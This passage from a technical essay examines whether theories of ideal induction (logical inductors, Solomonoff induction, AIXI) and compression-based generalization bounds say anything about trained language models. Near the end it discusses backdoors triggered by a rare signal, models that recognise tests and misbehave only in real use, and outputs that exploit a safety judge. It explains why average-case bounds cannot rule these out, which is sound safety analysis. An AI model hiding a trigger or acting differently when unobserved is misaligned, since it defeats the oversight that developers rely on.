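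The error term is another weakness, because it becomes small only on average over a huge range of computing budgets. For a fixed set of questions, the lowest error possible with j steps is at most 1 and cannot fall below zero, so repeatedly squaring the budget (to j², j⁴ and so on) can lower it by 0.01 or more at most 100 times. That leaves at most 100 exceptions in an infinite sequence of budgets. But squaring a million steps twice gives 10²⁴, close to the size of a large training run, and squaring again gives 10⁴⁸. The exceptions may therefore include every budget anyone could use.

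Even with a small ε, the guarantee applies only to error averaged over questions. If one question in a million is about whether an action is catastrophic, an estimator can get it completely wrong and add only a millionth to its average squared error. To prevent this, the developer would have to choose a distribution in which such questions are common.

### Bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but makes no decisions. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a related theory of choice. In each round their agent picks an option, states the reward it expects and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It compares itself with *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. A rational agent, by their definition, meets two conditions:

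- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must test it by following its advice. It may go on ignoring the hypothesis only if, in these tests, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take a sure 0.4 or a ticket that pays 1 if some distant digit of π is even. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If half the digits are even and they look random to the hypotheses, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, so the tests do not discredit this hypothesis. The agent must therefore eventually expect at least 0.49 in every round. By the first condition, it must also earn at least that much on average, which requires taking the ticket in most rounds.

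Oesterheld and his co-authors construct such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. The algorithm doesn't have to search for balanced prices, so it needs far less computation than a logical inductor. If each hypothesis takes about g(t) steps in round t, the agent takes about g(t) · q(t) steps, where q can be any easily computed function that grows without limit, however slowly.

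We can choose how many hypotheses, q(t), the agent considers in round t, but a slower-growing q delays when it first considers each one. If q(t) is log₂ t, each round takes little computation, but the agent doesn't consider hypothesis number 100 until round 2¹⁰⁰. If q(t) is t, the agent considers it in round 100, but round one million takes a million times as much computation as running one hypothesis. Even after the agent starts considering a hypothesis, the theorems do not limit how long it takes to learn from it.

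The theory also assumes that the agent sees its reward after every round. This rules out the long delays in the market example, where a bet on a distant digit cannot be settled until somebody calculates the digit.

For safety, the second condition is the most worrying. Suppose a hypothesis recommends a dangerous action and keeps predicting a reward of 0.9 while the agent expects 0.6. A few bad results are not enough to reject the hypothesis, because the total shortfall must grow without limit. Each test adds at most 0.9 to that total, so the agent must try the action infinitely often. The tests can become very rare, but as with asymptotically optimal agents, having to keep testing leads to ruin when the harm is irreversible.

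### What logical induction supports

Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a partial solution to logical uncertainty. They show that one computable procedure can have twelve properties that people had struggled to combine, and that all twelve follow from resistance to exploitation by efficient traders. This is an existence claim, so the lack of a convergence rate does not weaken it. But the theorem does not help someone who needs a probability for a particular conjecture by a deadline.

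There is some reason to expect better methods, because tests are easy in this field, as they were for communications engineers looking for practical codes. A developer can ask a system for the probabilities of 10,000 mathematical statements, settle the statements by calculation or proof, and score the answers. The scores would then be the reason to trust a new method on similar statements. For statements that nobody can settle, the developer would still have to assume that the method performs as well.

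The theorem supports arguments about self-trust because it shows that a computable reasoner can coherently trust its own later conclusions. A logical inductor avoids the Löbian obstacle, which limits systems such as the Gödel machine, by using probabilities instead of proofs. Roughly, conditional on its future self giving a sentence a probability above 90 per cent, it now gives that sentence a probability of at least about 90 per cent. It learns to do this without the usual paradoxes of self-reference, again because of continuity.

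The result is much narrower than what a self-improving AI would need. It covers beliefs about mathematics, but not goals or actions. The future self is a later stage of the same algorithm, whereas a self-improving system would have to judge a rewritten algorithm. The trust is also justified only in the limit. A developer who let a system act on its predicted future beliefs would need to know that the system had run long enough for this trust to be reliable, and the theorem provides no way to tell.

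The weakest claim is that capable AI systems will reason like logical inductors. The usual argument is that a capable system would notice any simple pattern in its own mistakes and correct it. That may well be true, but it is a claim about finite times, and the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain what happens in any finite period. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. The finite-prefix argument therefore applies, and observing a system's answers over a finite period could not show whether it was a logical inductor.

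A more useful version of the claim would name particular patterns and a deadline. For example, it could predict that after a certain amount of training, the probabilities a system assigns to a statement and its negation will add up to between 0.95 and 1.05. Researchers could test this in an afternoon, and a sum outside that range would count against the prediction.

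## Arguing from an ideal predictor to a trained network

A similar but more common claim is that language models already approximate Solomonoff induction, so its theorems apply to them. Wan and Mei (2025) make this claim in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland write more cautiously in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that some evidence suggests frontier AI systems "roughly approximate" the ideal. As Sterkenburg pointed out, any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some universal machine. The claim is therefore empty unless someone says how close the system is to the ideal and in what respect.

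### Close in predictions, in total loss or in prior

In the strictest sense, a network "approximates" the ideal predictor if, at every step, its probability for the next symbol is within some ε of the ideal's. Convergence then mostly carries over to the network, because once the ideal predictor has converged to the true probabilities, the network's are off by at most about ε.

No network can stay close to the ideal predictor on every sequence. For any network, Putnam's method builds a sequence on which the network never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, while the ideal predictor's probability for that bit tends to 1. A network might still stay close on the sequences that arise in practice, but nobody can compute the ideal predictor's predictions to check.

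Closeness in total loss is a more natural meaning, since developers train networks to minimise average log loss. Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng work out its consequences in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose that chance picks a data-generating process according to the universal prior. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's expected loss over a whole sequence exceeds the ideal's. Averaged over all processes, the network's total squared error, counted over every possible next symbol, exceeds the ideal's by at most 0.69η. For a single process with prior weight w, however, the bound on total squared error is about

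1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The first term is the usual penalty for an unlikely hypothesis. The second comes from approximation and can be enormous if w is small.

Li and Teng show that a loss this large is possible. Suppose the first 100 bits of a sequence have a probability of 2^(−100) under the ideal mixture. A new predictor copies the mixture's predictions except after that opening, where it gives each bit a probability of one half. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and only when that opening occurs, so it adds at most 2^(−100) bits on average. If η is a thousandth of a bit, the new predictor can therefore make about 10²⁷ useless predictions in a row on that sequence, although its average loss is almost as low as the mixture's.

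This predictor is hand-built, so the example shows what a small average gap allows, not what training produces. In practice, η may be much larger than a thousandth of a bit. A network that is 0.01 bits per token worse than the ideal predictor has an η of 10 bits after 1,000 tokens. Developers can measure their network's loss but not the ideal predictor's, so they don't know η.

Another of their theorems is more useful to developers. Suppose that a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training distribution. Compared with an ideal predictor for that family, the network's extra squared error, averaged over the family, is at most

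0.69 · (√(log₂(1/λ)) + √(η/λ))².

If η is 0.001, this is about 900 when λ is one in a million and about 6 when λ is 1 per cent. The theorem supports adding training data about rare situations that matter for safety, provided the network still reaches the same η. Adding data this way helps only with situations that somebody has thought of. When the training data are finite, the average bound also has an extra term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, at an unspecified rate.

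A network's prior could also be close to the ideal predictor's, if training favoured each function with a weight of about 2^(−program length). If the network also learned by something like Bayes' rule, the bound of log₂(1/w) on extra log loss would then apply to it. Whether either condition holds is an empirical question.

### Networks trained on random programs

Researchers can test the idea by training networks on the outputs of random programs. In the latest version, which Ebtekar and colleagues describe, Cowsik and co-authors (2026) evolve the program generator together with the network. Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, focus instead on the training objective. They prove that there are asymptotically optimal objectives that reward short descriptions for Transformers, the networks behind most language models. They also note that earlier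 theories of universal induction had not led directly to practical, scalable objectives.

Cowsik's group extended an experiment from *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024). In the original experiment, Grau-Moya's group generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and collected up to 256 symbols of output. They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on about 64 million sequences.

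Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a benchmark calculated from the program that generated each sequence. The networks never saw these programs, but the benchmark was loose. Errors rose with program length, as the theory would suggest. The team also trained networks on simpler data, for which a computer can calculate the exact Bayesian mixture. The largest Transformer matched the mixture's performance on this data, which is good evidence that a network can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture.

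The same networks failed in ways that Solomonoff induction would not. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, did better. Young reports that Genewein and colleagues, in a 2026 paper, attribute this failure to the way these Transformers encode each symbol's position. The problem may be fixable, but the theorems about the ideal did not predict it. Training on random programs improved accuracy only slightly on 15 other algorithmic tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the ideal's universality.

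If all seven instructions were equally likely, 64 million training samples would include any given opening of nine instructions about 1.6 times on average. A given program of 20 instructions would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing. How well a network predicts the outputs of longer programs therefore depends on how it generalises from shorter ones.

The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Wan and Mei found that Transformers improved more when fine-tuned on examples they had predicted badly than on examples they had predicted well. A Bayesian learner would do the same, but so would almost any learner, because badly predicted examples leave more room for improvement.

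### Monte Carlo AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first version of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) identifies the two parts of AIXI they replaced. The 2009 agent samples possible futures instead of searching all of them, and it replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, which mixes models that predict the next bit from a limited number of earlier bits. The agent learned small games from experience, including a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze.

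Context tree weighting has its own usable bound, which its inventors, Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens, published in 1995. If the best model in the mixture distinguishes 100 contexts, the method's extra log loss over a million bits is at most about 960 bits. But the method covers only sources with limited memory. If the limit is 100 bits, the agent may never learn a rule that depends on what happened 1,000 bits earlier. A theorem about Bayesian mixtures therefore still applies to Veness's agent, but the agent lacks the universality that arguments about AIXI rely on.

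Planning creates a further difficulty because an agent chooses which of its predictions to act on. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans, each really worth 0.5, and its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan that looks best will typically seem worth about 0.82. The errors average out to nearly zero across all the plans, but the agent picks the plan it overestimates most. Predictions that are accurate on average are therefore not enough to make an agent choose well.

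### What simplicity bias shows

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for something like the universal prior in untrained networks. According to Sterkenburg, they set the parameters of fully connected networks at random and examined which logical functions the networks computed. The probability of getting a given function fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so they measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns.

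Sterkenburg finds this interesting but objects to substituting it for the universal prior. The two can give the same string very different weights. A program of perhaps 1,000 bits can print the first million binary digits of π, so the universal prior gives that string a weight of at least about 2^(−1,000). A Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten the string, so a prior based on it would give the string a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000).

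Later work has found other reasons to expect simple solutions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small is already a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. They leave open whether this bias extends to all short programs and how it affects practical training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses evidence that the bias comes from ReLU, a common way of computing a unit's output, and that it suits image classification but not data in tables.

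This evidence supports the claim that networks favour some kinds of simple function, but it does not show which of two programs of several hundred bits a network would favour. The argument that the universal prior is malign depends on such comparisons.

### A bound that gives usable numbers

The universal prior can give useful numbers about a trained network even if the network does not approximate Solomonoff induction. Suppose that a trained model can be compressed to K bits, its n training examples are independent, and its loss on each lies between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its expected loss on new examples exceeds its training loss by at most

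√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof is short.

1. If we choose a model before seeing the data, the probability that its expected loss exceeds its loss on n examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
2. Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all models at once. Give each K-bit model a failure probability of δ · 2^(−K). With a suitable code, these add up to at most δ.
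3. Set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^(−K) and solve for ε.

For a model that compresses to 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes, the gap is at most about 0.02 with 10¹⁰ examples and 0.59 with 10⁷. Program length matters much less here than in universal search because it appears under a square root instead of in an exponent. The choice of reference machine also matters little, since an extra 100,000 bits would raise K by 1 per cent and the bound by half a per cent.

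Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, emphasises that the prior in this calculation need not be the one the training method uses. A poor match loosens the bound but doesn't make it false. To calculate the bound, a developer can train a model by any method, measure its training loss, compress the model file and put the compressed size into the formula. Gradient descent has already found a program, so the developer doesn't have to search through all 2^K.

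### Bounds for language models

Researchers have applied such bounds to systems closer to the ones developers use. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers language models that judge whether another model's outputs are safe. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training that rewards answers a program can check. Its bounds rely on aggressive compression.

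A generalization bound is *vacuous* if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but it counted whole documents as examples. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, the models had to be compressed so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, using a bound that does not require the tokens to be independent. They calculated bounds for publicly available versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models, already compressed to about two bits per parameter, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

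| Model | Upper bound on loss, bits per token | Upper bound on wrong next-token guesses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the weakest guarantee because of its size. At two bits per parameter, the formula above allows a gap in the error rate of about 6 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters, and about 20 points for one with ten times as many.

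Lotfi and colleagues also checked whether simple word statistics could explain such figures. They used a smaller dataset and a Markov chain, which predicts from counts of how often each token follows the few before it. The best bound for the Markov chain was 10.5 bits per token, while the bound for the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was 7.6.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on the gap between a model's training loss and its expected loss on new text. The bounds shrink as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion. The paper tests them on the open-source Pythia models. In a typical example, the gap is at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with a training loss of about 2 nats and a loss of about 11 nats for random guessing. The real gap is usually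 tiny when a model sees its training text only a few times, so this bound is very loose.

Wilson uses results like these to argue that deep learning does not need a new theory of generalisation. Many researchers were puzzled that a network could fit random labels perfectly and still generalise well when trained on real ones. Wilson replies that a polynomial with powers up to 150 can do both if a penalty discourages the higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the higher powers only when the data require them. The compression bound also separates the two cases, because a network that has memorised random labels does not compress well. For one network with millions of parameters, such a bound guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

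This explains how a model that could fit anything can still generalise, but not why training finds compressible models. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that gap in their own work. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects that recent explanations rely on the simplicity of individual models without a proof connecting that simplicity to generalisation. The compression bound provides such a connection, but only if we choose the compression method before seeing the data. Otherwise we could pick a method that gives any model we like a short description.

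### Failures that an average conceals

With a gap of 0.02, a model with no training errors could still fail on one new input in 50. A sharper bound of about (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n applies in that case, but it still requires about 7 trillion examples to guarantee a failure rate below one in a million for a model of 10⁷ bits. A developer can get the same guarantee with 99 per cent confidence if the finished model passes only 4.6 million fresh tests without a failure. The number of tests doesn't depend on K because the model is chosen before it is tested. A developer who wants assurance about a particular model should therefore test it, and use the bound mainly to understand why training works.

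Neither method can rule out failures that somebody deliberately triggers. Suppose a hidden rule makes a model misbehave whenever it reads a particular 100-bit signal. A random input of that length matches the signal with probability 2^(−100), so the rule has almost no effect on average loss. If the rule takes 10,000 bits to describe, it adds 0.1 per cent to a K of 10⁷ and 0.05 per cent to the bound on the gap, so the guarantee is practically the same with or without the rule. A model that recognises tests and misbehaves only in real use could also have a low average loss.

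The guarantee also depends on the distribution of text. Lotfi and colleagues bound the loss when the next token is drawn afresh after a passage from the training data, and they state that their bounds do not cover different passages. An estimate of the bounded quantity correlates closely with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes, but this is evidence about capability, not safety. Fine-tuning LLaMA2 for dialogue made it more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text, so the chat versions have worse bounds than the original models.

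The new bounds for safety judges are closer to what developers need, but they assume that the model being judged is fixed. If developers train that model to satisfy the judge, its outputs change and the bound no longer applies to them. Training would also reward any output that exploits the judge's mistakes, however rare such outputs were before.

### Which claims carry over

Impossibility results that cover all computable predictors apply to a network whether or not it approximates the ideal. Putnam's argument, for example, implies that no network can learn every computable pattern.

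Limits on what anyone can learn from the available information also apply to trained networks. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a version of Solomonoff induction with access to everything its builders know. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can achieve a lower total log loss only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. If the available information doesn't determine which of two rules people intended, a better architecture cannot reliably identify the right one, and the builders need to supply more information.

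Claims about average performance carry over to a trained network when someone has measured its compressed size and training loss, and new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. But the claim that a predictor makes a limited number of errors in every computable environment is no longer useful when the predictor only approximates the ideal. Although the total may remain finite, it can be as large as 10²⁷ in a rare environment.

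Claims that a network will pursue reward as AIXI would, or contain a program with aims of its own, require evidence from the network itself. Researchers can look for that evidence by comparing how the network behaves in tests it can recognise and in what appears to be real use, by varying its training, or by examining its internal computations. The theory can still suggest experiments. For example, researchers could train a network until its average loss is very low, then measure its errors after openings that occur in only one training sequence in a million. If those errors were no larger than elsewhere, that would be evidence that ordinary training does not produce the failures in Li and Teng's example, at least for openings of that rarity.
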